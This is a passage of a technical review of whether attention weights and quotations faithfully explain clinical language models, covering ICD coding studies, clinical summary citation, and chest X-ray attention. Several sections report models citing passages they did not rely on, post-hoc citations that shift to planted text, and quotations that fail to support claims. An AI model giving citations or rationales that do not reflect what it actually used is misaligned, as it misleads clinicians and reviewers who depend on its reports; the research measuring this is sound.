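These scores also cover codes that the model failed to predict. Attention's recall@5 was 44.5 per cent for codes the model predicted correctly and 31.9 per cent for codes it missed, so attention often gave high weight to the coder's evidence even when the model rejected the code. A coder therefore can't conclude from a high weight on "pneumonia" that the word led the model to predict the code.

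### Attention on brackets and asterisks

Edin and colleagues found that attention often gave its highest weights to tokens with no letters or digits, such as brackets, asterisks and line breaks. These make up 32.2 per cent of the tokens in the test records but only 5.8 per cent of those in the coders' evidence. They are common in the records partly because MIMIC-III replaces names and dates with placeholders made of brackets and asterisks.

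In some training runs of the standard model, almost none of the five most attended tokens were of this kind, and in others up to about half were. Runs with more punctuation among these tokens had lower agreement with coders and lower comprehensiveness, with correlations of about −0.9 for both. Expert agreement and faithfulness go together here because the same fault lowers both. A developer who trained the model several times and kept the run that agreed best with coders would probably also get a heat map with higher comprehensiveness.

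Edin and colleagues hypothesise that the encoder stores information about the surrounding text at these uninformative positions, where the attention layer picks it up. Training doesn't penalise the model for using one position rather than another, so the location can differ from run to run. This would explain why attention's scores vary so much. Input × gradient follows the whole path back to the original tokens, and its recall@5 varied much less.

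The hypothesis would also explain attention's poor sufficiency. Suppose the encoder copies "hypertension" into the vector of a nearby bracket, and the bracket gets the highest weight. If an analyst keeps the bracket but masks the word, the encoder has nothing to copy, so the output falls.

Edin and colleagues didn't directly test where the encoder stores information. Attention rollout, one attempt to trace it, averages the attention matrices within each layer of the encoder, adds a term for information that bypasses the layer, and multiplies the results together to estimate how much each token contributed to each final position. The estimate was poor here, as the table shows. This is stronger evidence against rollout than against the hypothesis, since other researchers had already criticised the method.

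An invented example shows what multiplying by the gradient score can and can't repair.

| Token | Attention | Input × gradient | AttInGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| "severe" | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| "hypertension" | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| "[" | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

Attention ranks the bracket first, and AttInGrad correctly moves "hypertension" to the top. But if the encoder had moved nearly everything to the bracket, the attention weights might be 0.02 for "hypertension" and 0.90 for the bracket. The products would then be 0.018 and 0.09, and the bracket would still rank first. AttInGrad can promote a word only if attention gives it some weight. This fits the finding that AttInGrad also did worse in the runs where more punctuation ranked at the top.

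To see how much of AttInGrad's advantage came from filtering punctuation, Edin and colleagues set the scores of all punctuation tokens to zero. They measured agreement with the experts by F1, counting tokens above a cut-off as highlighted. Attention's F1 rose from 36.5 to 40.2 per cent, and AttInGrad's from 41.5 to 42.4. They conclude that AttInGrad does more than filter punctuation. The remaining gap of 2.2 points is only about one and a half standard errors if we treat the two sets of runs as independent, so their conclusion is plausible but not firm.

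The filter changes only the display. A coder would find the filtered heat map more convincing, although the model still takes its information from the bracket's vector. Edin and colleagues don't report comprehensiveness or sufficiency for the filtered scores.

### What training on expert evidence changed

Cheng and colleagues' training raised attention's F1 from 36.6 to 42.2 per cent, but the gradient methods' scores barely changed. If the model had learned to rely on more of the coders' evidence, the scores of other explanation methods should have risen too.

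| Ranking | F1, ordinary training | F1, trained on evidence | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, trained on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.6 | 42.2 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 | 43.0 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Input × gradient | 31.6 | 32.0 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9 | 32.2 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| DeepLIFT | 31.2 | 31.3 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Edin and colleagues infer that training on evidence mainly improved attention as an explanation and did little to change the model's underlying logic. The smaller gap between attention and AttInGrad also supports this. The gap was 4.9 points after ordinary training and 0.8 after training on evidence, as one would expect if AttInGrad and training on evidence both correct the same misplaced attention weights.

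The spread across runs supports the difference between attention and gradients. Attention's rise of 5.6 points is nearly three standard errors, while the rise of 0.4 for input × gradient is less than one. Coding accuracy barely changed, with an F1 of 67.7 per cent before and 67.5 after, but this is weaker support because a model can rely on different words and remain equally accurate, as Metzner and colleagues found with pathology reports.

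The sufficiency scores complicate the inference, because after the training they got worse by 0.08 or 0.09 for all three gradient methods and by 0.12 or 0.13 for AttInGrad and attention. Comprehensiveness hardly changed for any of them. If the training had changed only how the final attention layer weights tokens, the gradient methods' sufficiency should have stayed about the same. So the training also changed how the model responds to a record with most of its tokens masked. The model may now depend more on the surrounding text, or it may handle masked records less well, and the scores can't distinguish between these.

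Training on expert evidence therefore raised attention's agreement with the coders without a comparable gain in faithfulness. This doesn't show that faithfulness fell, because the scores come from differently trained models. Edin's work on normalised AOPC warns against comparing such scores across models, and the coding study criticises two earlier papers for doing so. The coding study then makes a similar comparison, between attention in the evidence-trained model (0.42) and AttInGrad in the model trained with masking (0.18). Most of that gap comes from the change of model, since attention alone scores 0.24 in the model trained with masking and switching to AttInGrad lowers this by 0.06.

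Only 181 of about 47,900 training records had marked evidence, so the result doesn't rule out a larger change in the model's logic with more marked evidence. Gradients might also miss a modest change if they are a noisy measure of what a model relies on.

A more direct test would mask the coders' evidence in the input to both models and compare how far their outputs fall. If training on evidence had made one model rely on it, that model's output should fall further. Masking random words would serve as a control.

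Two of the schemes that used no evidence had the opposite effect. Penalising large gradients raised F1 for input × gradient from 31.6 to 33.0 per cent, and masking raised it to 33.1, while F1 for attention rose by about a point or less. These results are closer to what we would expect if the models had started to use more relevant words, but the gains are small. Edin and colleagues also checked whether these models concentrated importance on fewer tokens and found no clear difference.

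Combining masking with AttInGrad gave them a recall@5 of 45.5 per cent, which matched the expert agreement of Cheng and colleagues' approach (45.3 per cent), although that approach used marked evidence. They describe their own approach as fully unsupervised. This is right for recall@5, but Beckh and colleagues point out that the cut-off for the F1 scores still came from annotated records.

The comparisons between schemes also depend on a few unusual runs. The scheme with harmful changes to the word vectors at first had the lowest F1 for attention among the models without evidence (35.4 ± 8.3). It had the second highest (37.7 ± 1.1) after Edin and colleagues retrained those models and tested them on 242 records.

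### 150 newly annotated records

MDACE has a weakness that affects all these results. Its coders assigned codes from scratch, and on average only 37 per cent of the codes in a record overlap with the original MIMIC-III codes on which most models train. Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, measured the effect on PLM-ICD, the transformer that Edin's group had adapted. Its precision@8, the share of correct codes among the eight that the model ranks as most likely, was 78 per cent with the original codes and 55 per cent with MDACE's codes for the same hospital stays. Some of the model's apparent misses in Edin's tests may therefore reflect different coding habits.

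To build RD-IV-10, Li and colleagues started from the codes already assigned to 150 discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV. An annotator with a medical degree marked all the text that supported each code, including drugs and whole sentences. RD-IV-10 has 2.4 marked passages per code, with an average length of 5.4 tokens, compared with 1.2 passages averaging 2.1 tokens in MDACE.

The broader labels include repeated mentions that MDACE omits, but some are debatable. For the code for long-term use of drugs that prevent blood clots, the annotator marked every mention of Plavix, aspirin and clopidogrel, as well as a sentence about the patient declining cardiac catheterisation. Li and colleagues defend marking that sentence as support for continued treatment, but a model could assign the code correctly without it. A second annotator checked some of the codes in 13 records, and the two annotators' selections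 had a token F1 of 53 per cent.

Li and colleagues then compared three models, each trained once. CAML is Mullenbach and colleagues' convolutional model, and LAAT has a recurrent encoder. The table gives each model's precision@8 on the full set of MIMIC-IV codes with the whole text, with only the 200 most attended tokens, and with those 200 removed. The last column gives the F1 between the most attended tokens and the expert's evidence in 64 of the annotated records. A token counts as found wherever it occurs in the record.

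| Model | Whole text | 200 tokens kept | 200 tokens removed | Overlap with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAML | 66.1 | 48.4 | 54.8 | 6.5 |
| LAAT | 69.0 | 60.5 | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| PLM-ICD | 69.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 8.8 |

PLM-ICD keeps most of its precision when given only about 13 per cent of the text, and loses nearly half its precision when that text is removed. The paper has no random control, but it reports that removing the least attended tenth of the text lowers precision@8 only to 68.7, while removing the most attended tenth lowers it to 37.0. The attention ranking clearly contains information about which text the model's predictions depend on.

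The ranking of the three models by faithfulness depends on the test. PLM-ICD performs best when given only the attended text (sufficiency), but LAAT's performance drops most when that text is removed (comprehensiveness). Li and colleagues suggest that PLM-ICD's pretraining helps it extract information from whatever text remains. If so, its smaller drop reflects the model more than its attention weights. In this study, the models rank in the same order on agreement with the expert as on sufficiency, whereas in Edin's study agreement followed comprehensiveness.

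The accuracy lost by keeping only 200 tokens depends heavily on how it is measured. Li and colleagues report that PLM-ICD's accuracy falls by 10 per cent for the 50 most common codes and 25 per cent for the full set. But the drop from 69.8 to 63.1 is for the full set and is about 10 per cent, so they may have swapped the two figures.

Their precision scores for the most common codes also look unreliable. CAML's precision fell from 63.5 to 49.8 even when it kept 96 per cent of the text, but its F1 fell by less than two points. The F1 scores are more coherent. Two hundred tokens are apparently enough for common diagnoses but far too few for rare ones. Pooled across codes, PLM-ICD's F1 fell from 73.4 to 70.1 on the 50 most common codes and from 58.3 to 46.6 on the full set. When every code counts equally, however rare, its F1 on the full set fell from 19.7 to 6.7.

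### Two hundred highlighted tokens, fourteen marked ones

The overlap between the models' highlights and the human explanations is below 10 per cent mostly because of the number of tokens Li and colleagues selected. They conclude that the highlights "do not align with human explanations", and in one case study they describe PLM-ICD's highlights as randomly distributed.

In their annotated records, the expert marked an average of about 14 tokens per code, after the text is split up the way PLM-ICD reads it. If the model highlights 200 tokens, at least 186 of them must be wrong by the expert's standard. Even a perfect ranking, with all the marked tokens among the 200, would have a precision of 7 per cent and an F1 of about 13 per cent. The maximum is about 16 per cent for the more lenient score in the table, so PLM-ICD's 8.8 is more than half of what any ranking could achieve. (The scores that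 the paper labels as 200 tokens match its appendix results for the top 10 per cent of tokens. The appendix scores for exactly 200 tokens are slightly lower, and the argument is the same.)

The same rule would have made Edin's results look even worse. The recall and precision in that study imply that annotators marked an average of 3.6 tokens per code. With 200 tokens highlighted, even a perfect ranking would get an F1 of 3.5 per cent, less than a tenth of what attention achieved with a cut-off fitted to the annotations.

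On the 50 most common codes, PLM-ICD's exact overlap rose from 2.8 to 9.5 per cent when Li and colleagues selected 50 tokens instead of 200. They didn't test smaller selections. Selection size also makes the comparison with their other sources of evidence unfair, because a language model, which had the highest overlap, could choose how much text to select for each code.

The stricter scores, which require a token to match in the same position, are probably too low. PLM-ICD scores only 4.3 per cent, against a maximum of 13. But its recall stays at about a third as the selection grows from 10 to 90 per cent of the text, by which point it is far below chance. The number of matches even falls, from 4,256 with 40 per cent of the tokens selected to 4,015 with 60 per cent. This should be impossible, because both selections come from the same ranking and the larger one contains everything in the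 smaller. The most likely cause is a fault in aligning the expert's labels with the model's tokens.

The lenient score avoids part of this fault. By this score, the tenth of the text that PLM-ICD attends to most contains 56 per cent of the distinct tokens in the expert's evidence. That tenth contains roughly a fifth of all the distinct tokens in a record, so it covers the expert's vocabulary far better than an unrelated selection would. However, common words such as "of" can match anywhere, which inflates the score. The true overlap in position probably lies between the two measures, and measuring it would require a corrected alignment.

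Li and colleagues also repeated Cheng and colleagues' idea on a much larger scale. They trained attention on evidence that a language model, rather than coders, had labelled in about 83,000 records. Coding accuracy again stayed the same. With 50 tokens selected, exact overlap rose from 9.5 to 10.6 per cent.

The small gain may be partly due to the training objective, which pushes the weight of every marked token towards 1. The weights have to sum to 1, so several tokens in a marked phrase can't all reach that target. Since Li and colleagues didn't compute gradient scores or run removal tests on this model, the experiment doesn't show whether more evidence changes what a model relies on.

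### What the removal scores measure

The two studies also measure faithfulness differently. Edin and colleagues record the change in the model's own output for a code, while Li and colleagues record the change in precision against the correct codes. Precision, like the error curves in the depression study, can stay the same when the output changes. If masking lowers the probability of a correct code from 0.95 to 0.60 and the code stays among the eight most likely, Edin's measure shows a 37 per cent drop and Li's shows no change.

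Attention's comprehensiveness of 0.82 in one study is compatible with PLM-ICD's 48 per cent loss of precision in the other, since both indicate that the attended text matters to the prediction. The large difference in expert agreement, 37 per cent against less than 10, comes mostly from the number of tokens highlighted (a few in one study and 200 in the other), the longer annotations and the probable alignment fault. Neither result shows that attention in the MIMIC-IV models is much less plausible than in the MIMIC-III models.

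Both studies compare highlights with evidence only for codes that an annotator accepted. When a model assigns a wrong code, it has no marked evidence to compare with, and Beckh and colleagues recommend at least reporting how many such codes there are. A coder reviewing suggestions would most need a faithful explanation in these cases, but only the removal tests can assess whether the explanations are faithful there.

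## Do attention weights explain large language models that read clinical text?

Attention in a large language model can help a clinician find the passage that supports a statement, but apparently no study of clinical text has shown that it identifies the passage the model used. The depression and coding models compute one set of weights per interview or per code just before the output, but a language model that writes a summary has no such final set to display.

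### From millions of weights to one score per sentence

These models generate text one token at a time. Each layer has several attention heads, and at each step every head assigns weights that sum to 1 across the earlier tokens, which include the instructions, the record and the model's output so far. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) gives the example of a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, or 1,152 heads. If such a model read a record of 1,000 tokens and wrote a summary of 100, its heads would assign about 115 million weights to the record's tokens.

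To show one score per source sentence, a developer has to combine these numbers. A common way is to average over all layers and heads, sum the averages within each source sentence, and then combine the results for all the tokens of one generated sentence. Averaging counts a head that copies facts from the record the same as one that follows punctuation. Summing favours long sentences, because if every token had the same weight, a 30-token sentence would score three times as high as a 10-token one. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming* instead takes the mean within each region, which removes the advantage of length but dilutes the effect of a single decisive word in a long sentence.

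Mixing is also a bigger problem in large language models than in the models with one encoder and one attention layer on top, because each transformer layer mixes information between positions again. In the upper layers, a weight on "effusion" therefore applies to a vector that may contain a good deal of information from the preceding text.

Much of the attention weight goes to what researchers call attention sinks, which are tokens with hardly any content. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the first token sometimes receives 20 to 50 per cent of all attention, even when it only marks the start of the text. An attention head's weights must sum to 1, so when no token is relevant, most of the weight goes to the first token, which is always available.

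Larger models will probably still put much of their attention on the first token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that this pattern is useful because it limits how much the other tokens mix, and that it grows stronger with model size and longer training texts. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found that language tags and punctuation absorbed the attention in a translation model, and it recommends filtering them out before any analysis. The first token is easy to leave out of a heat map because it lies outside the record. Punctuation is harder to handle, since a medication list full of commas and slashes could receive high total attention even if its drugs didn't matter to the summary.

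### Auditing clinical summaries

In *From Attribution to Abstention*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether averaged attention can link each sentence of a clinical summary to its source. They used 1,662 online doctor-patient consultations, 257 of which included a photograph, and 1,603 chest X-ray reports. For the X-ray reports, the models had to condense the findings into a short impression. The models were Qwen3-8B, which is general-purpose, and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, which had further training on medical images and text.

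For each generated token, their method averages the attention weights over all layers and heads, adds them up within each source sentence and assigns the token to the sentence with the highest total. A source sentence becomes a citation if enough of the summary sentence's tokens are assigned to it. Suppose a summary sentence has ten tokens, of which six are assigned to the second source sentence, three to the fourth and one to the first. With a threshold of 30 per cent, the summary sentence cites the second and the fourth.

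On the X-ray reports, these citations matched the reference labels with an F1 of 92 per cent for Qwen and 97 per cent for HuatuoGPT, against 27 and 28 per cent for random citations. On the text-only consultations, Qwen scored 88 per cent and HuatuoGPT 94 per cent, but each model's citations matched the full reference set exactly only about 60 per cent of the time.

Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced the reference labels. It received the numbered source sentences and one summary sentence, and picked the sources from which the summary sentence "is derived". Because Claude saw only the text, it could judge which source sentences support the summary sentence, but not which ones Qwen or HuatuoGPT had used to write it. A high F1 therefore means agreement with Claude's judgment, just as a high recall@k means agreement with an expert's. Yan and colleagues checked 100 of the labels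 by hand and describe the agreement as consistent with earlier work, but give no figure.

Their comparison methods also look too weak to be informative. When Qwen was asked to name its sources, it scored 29 per cent on the X-ray reports, barely above random, and matching sentences by vector similarity scored only 35 per cent. Yet in one report the source reads "Right PICC line ends at low SVC" and the summary reads "Right PICC line terminates in low SVC". Counting shared words would find that source and would have been a harder baseline to beat.

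Even so, citations this accurate would save a clinician time, and Yan and colleagues recommend them for navigating the source. But a correct citation does not guarantee the statement it accompanies. Of HuatuoGPT's sentences with exactly the right citations, 37 per cent still contained something the source did not fully support.

### Detecting unsupported statements

Yan and colleagues then used the same weights to look for such statements. They scored each generated token by the total attention on its most attended source sentence, then combined the token scores into one score for each summary sentence. A low score should indicate that the model wrote the sentence without a clear source. Claude again supplied the labels, which marked about 38 per cent of each model's sentences as not fully supported.

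The table gives the AUC for telling supported sentences from the rest.

| Score | HuatuoGPT (medical) | Qwen3-8B (general) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, best way of combining tokens | 0.767 | 0.586 |
| Attention, average over tokens | 0.767 | 0.518 |
| Similarity to the closest source sentence | 0.764 | 0.697 |
| Random | 0.507 | 0.504 |

For Qwen, the general model, attention did clearly worse than a small sentence-comparison model that doesn't use Qwen's internals. Even the 0.586 slightly overstates how well attention did, because Yan and colleagues tried six ways of combining the token scores and report the best one for each model. The plain average, which worked best for HuatuoGPT, was close to useless for Qwen.

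They attribute the gap to medical training, which they think sharpens a model's attention to clinical content. This is possible, but HuatuoGPT was built on an older model, Qwen2.5-VL, so the two models being compared differ in more than medical training. Comparing HuatuoGPT with the model it was trained from would be a cleaner test.

Formatting may also account for some of the gap. In both of the paper's X-ray examples, Qwen began with the heading "IMPRESSION:", which Claude labelled unsupported although its attention score was among the highest in the summary. If Qwen wrote such headings more often than HuatuoGPT, they would lower its AUC for reasons unrelated to its clinical statements.

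The worked examples make the score look better than it is. All four come from Qwen and use the plain average, a combination with an AUC of only 0.518, yet in them the score closely follows the support for each sentence. The score also falls from the start of each summary to the end. Yan and colleagues attribute this to dilution, because as a summary gets longer, the model has more text to attend to besides the record. Speculation tends to come last in these summaries, so a score based only on a sentence's position would also look good on them, but the paper doesn't report position as a baseline.

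The scores are also very small. In one example with a five-sentence source report, a summary sentence scores 0.022. Under the method's formula, this means that the most attended source sentence received 2.2 per cent of the attention on average, so all five together received at most 11 per cent. The other 89 per cent or more went to the instructions, special markers and the summary itself.

With HuatuoGPT, withholding the fifth of sentences with the lowest scores raised the share of fully supported sentences from 61.7 to 72.6 per cent. About 82 per cent of the withheld sentences were therefore faulty, so it is worth flagging low-scoring sentences for a clinician. But about 57 per cent of the faulty sentences would remain in the summary, so unflagged sentences still need checking.

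Yan and colleagues call a summary faithful when the record supports it, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg apply the word to explanations. *EviGen* (2026), a study of written clinical rationales, uses the word for how closely a quotation matches the wording of the note. Neither the summary measure nor the quotation measure tests what the model relied on, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their attribution is "correlational, not causal".

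One of their examples shows how much support and reliance can differ. A patient mentions weight gain and infertility, and Qwen adds that the skin condition is often linked to polycystic ovary syndrome, which may explain the infertility. The sentence has the lowest score in the summary, which is a correct warning because nobody in the consultation mentioned that syndrome. But Qwen might never have brought it up if the patient hadn't mentioned infertility, in which case the patient's answer strongly influenced a statement it doesn't support. Deleting the answer and measuring the probability of the same sentence would show whether it did.

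### Learning which heads to count

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, start from this kind of deletion. They define a source as influential if removing it makes the model less likely to generate the same text, and they distinguish this from a source that merely supports the text. Their method, AT2, learns from removal experiments how much each attention head should count. The score of a source s is

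θ₁a₁(s) + θ₂a₂(s) + … + θ_H a_H(s)

where a₁(s) is the attention that the first head pays to s, averaged over the generated tokens, H is the number of heads in the whole model, and θ₁ to θ_H are the learned coefficients.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients from 2,000 texts and the model's responses to them. For each text, they ran the model 32 times, each time blocking attention to each source token with a probability of one half. They then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining tokens predicted the probability of the original response as well as possible. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but it only has to be done once. For a new text, the method needs only the attention weights.

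Weighting the heads by coefficients can rank sentences differently from averaging them, as an example with two heads shows. Suppose the first head puts 0.02 on sentence A and 0.30 on sentence B, and the second puts 0.40 on A and 0.02 on B. The averages are 0.21 for A and 0.16 for B, so A ranks first. If removal experiments show that only the first head tracks which sentences matter, the coefficients might be 0.9 and 0.1. The scores are then 0.06 for A and 0.27 for B, so B ranks first.

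Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on news summaries and question answering with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and on the written reasoning of a third model. It predicted the effects of removal better than gradients or averaged attention, which did quite badly for Phi-3.5-mini. It did about as well as a method that runs many removals for each response, and used less than half the computation of one ordinary run. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task, so a hospital might not need thousands of its own records to fit them.

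Yan and colleagues used plain averaging, which works for some models and fails for others even outside medicine. The weak result for Qwen may therefore be due more to the averaging than to Qwen's lack of medical training. Fitting coefficients for both models would test this directly.

The method has the same problems with unusual inputs as removal tests. It also treats the effects of removing text as additive, so it can't represent a finding that the record states twice. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming*, which also predicts removal effects from attention, learns only from examples that the model answered correctly, so it is uncertain whether its scores are reliable for wrong answers, where a clinician most needs them. Nobody appears to have tried learned coefficients on clinical text.

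### Quotations from the record

A developer can also have a language model quote the evidence, as Prakrankamanant and colleagues did for the depression interviews and Li and colleagues did for medical coding. This doesn't require access to attention weights, which companies that offer models online usually don't provide.

In *From Documents to Spans*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to write a quotation and then the code it justifies. The training data were about 200,000 short phrases paired with codes and only 248 complete documents with marked evidence. They compared the quotations with the professional coders' evidence in MDACE, and also used GPT-5.1 to judge whether the two matched in meaning.

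| Measure, per cent | Trained on documents only | Trained on documents and phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation appears word for word in the record | 99.3 | 98.9 |
| Any overlap with a coder's evidence | 67.1 | 74.5 |
| Overlap (intersection over union) above half | 47.0 | 54.2 |
| Recall, matched by meaning | 64.6 | 73.9 |
| F1, matched by meaning | 67.4 | 71.9 |

The last two rows imply a precision of about 70 per cent for both models, if recall and F1 come from the same counts. The phrases therefore helped the model find more of the coders' evidence but didn't make an individual quotation more likely to match. Some of the 30 per cent of quotations that didn't match are probably valid, because repeated mentions are often unmarked in MDACE.

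Because the model writes the quotation before the code, the code can depend on the quotation, but it doesn't have to. The whole record is still in the model's input when it writes the code, so the model could have chosen hypertension because of a drug list and then quoted the diagnosis line, as it was trained to do. The paper evaluates the quotations without a removal test.

An accurate quotation may not support the statement beside it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had fourteen models answer 222 questions from four clinical guidelines and back every claim with a quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a word-for-word quotation to 98.0 per cent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 per cent. Most of the other claims could have been supported, since the share with full support rose to 85.1 per cent when the researchers searched the sections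 the model had read for better quotations. GPT-5 mini did best of the fourteen, reaching 78.3 per cent with its own quotations.

A quotation can support a claim even if the model didn't use it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, therefore call a citation faithful only if the source both supports the statement and causally affected it. For example, a model that knows from training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can answer from memory, then cite any document that agrees. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that the output text can be identical whether the model used the document or its memory, so reading the text more carefully won't show which it used.

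Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how easily such citations move from one passage to another. They copied four words from a model's answer into a retrieved passage the model had not cited, then asked the question again. One model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited his biography. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot of a Batman cartoon. In three question sets based on Wikipedia, 9 to 15 per cent of citations moved to the altered passage. In a fourth set, based on web pages, 3 per cent did.

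In one variant, the altered passage was already cited elsewhere in the answer. The model cited it in 79 to 90 per cent of cases after the change, but in 100 per cent of cases in the control without the planted words, so the high rate does not show that those words attracted the citation. None of the questions was clinical, and a citation that stays the same is not necessarily faithful.

*Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (Andrew, 2026) measured both overlap and removal on invented patient notes. A Mistral model had to decide whether a diagnosis came before, during or after a treatment, quote the evidence, and decline to answer if the note contained none. When it answered, its quotations covered 85 per cent of the reference passages, and 86 per cent of the quoted text lay within them. When an editing model removed the timing information without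 leaving signs of the edit, the share of notes the Mistral model answered fell from 75.6 to 27.7 per cent.

So the model did depend on the evidence in many notes, but it still answered for more than a quarter of the notes whose evidence had been removed. The quotations alone would not have revealed this. The result also depended on the method, because when a note was left intact except for an added sentence saying that the timing had been omitted, the model stopped answering altogether, presumably because of that sentence. Andrew also used the same Mistral model to edit the notes, check the edits and take the test. The editor removed what it identified as the evidence, not the words that the model had quoted, so the experiment doesn't test individual quotations.

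*HiMA-MDD* (Chen and Peng, 2026) describes a system for depression interviews that scores each PHQ-8 item from a limited selection of exchanges and records the answers it cites. The first score for an item can depend only on the selected exchanges, a restriction that a heat map does not impose, although a later step sees a condensed version of the interview. The paper illustrates the quotations with a single participant, and does not compare them with expert labels or test the effect of removing them. One of the two answers cited for depressed mood begins "Yes. That's one thing I've been diagnosed with". Similar exchanges about an earlier diagnosis gave models a shortcut in DAIC-WOZ.

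Researchers could test the effect of removing sentences on existing data with little extra work. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (2025) already has sentence labels that a clinician reviewed, and a task in which models answer questions about a hospital stay and cite sentences from the notes. Researchers could delete each cited sentence, along with any others that repeat it, and check whether the answer changes more than it does when they delete uncited sentences of the same length.

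### Overlap and occlusion on chest X-rays

Such a study could follow work on medical images. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, compared the attention of models that answer questions about chest X-rays with the areas radiologists had marked. As a control, they moved the marked areas elsewhere. They also covered each of 256 squares of the image in turn to see how much the answer changed.

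For the basic version of Google's MedGemma, the radiologists' areas received less attention than the shifted or random ones. Attention also correlated slightly negatively with the effect of covering a square (−0.05 to −0.17 for MedGemma and its fine-tuned versions). On a second set of X-rays the correlation was slightly positive, about 0.06, so attention probably carried almost no information about which squares mattered. Covering one square at a time can miss evidence spread over several, just as leave-one-out can miss the importance of repeated findings. But gradient maps for two conventional X-ray classifiers did better than shuffled maps on the overlap measures, so those measures can detect a good map.

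One model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the image 99.1 per cent of the time. It had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it relied on the image too little for this to make it an exception. A study of clinical summaries would need the same check, because a model can write "no acute abnormality" without using the report. After that check, the study could start with the X-ray reports that Yan and colleagues used, which would take little compute. With five sentences in a report, deleting each in turn takes five extra runs.
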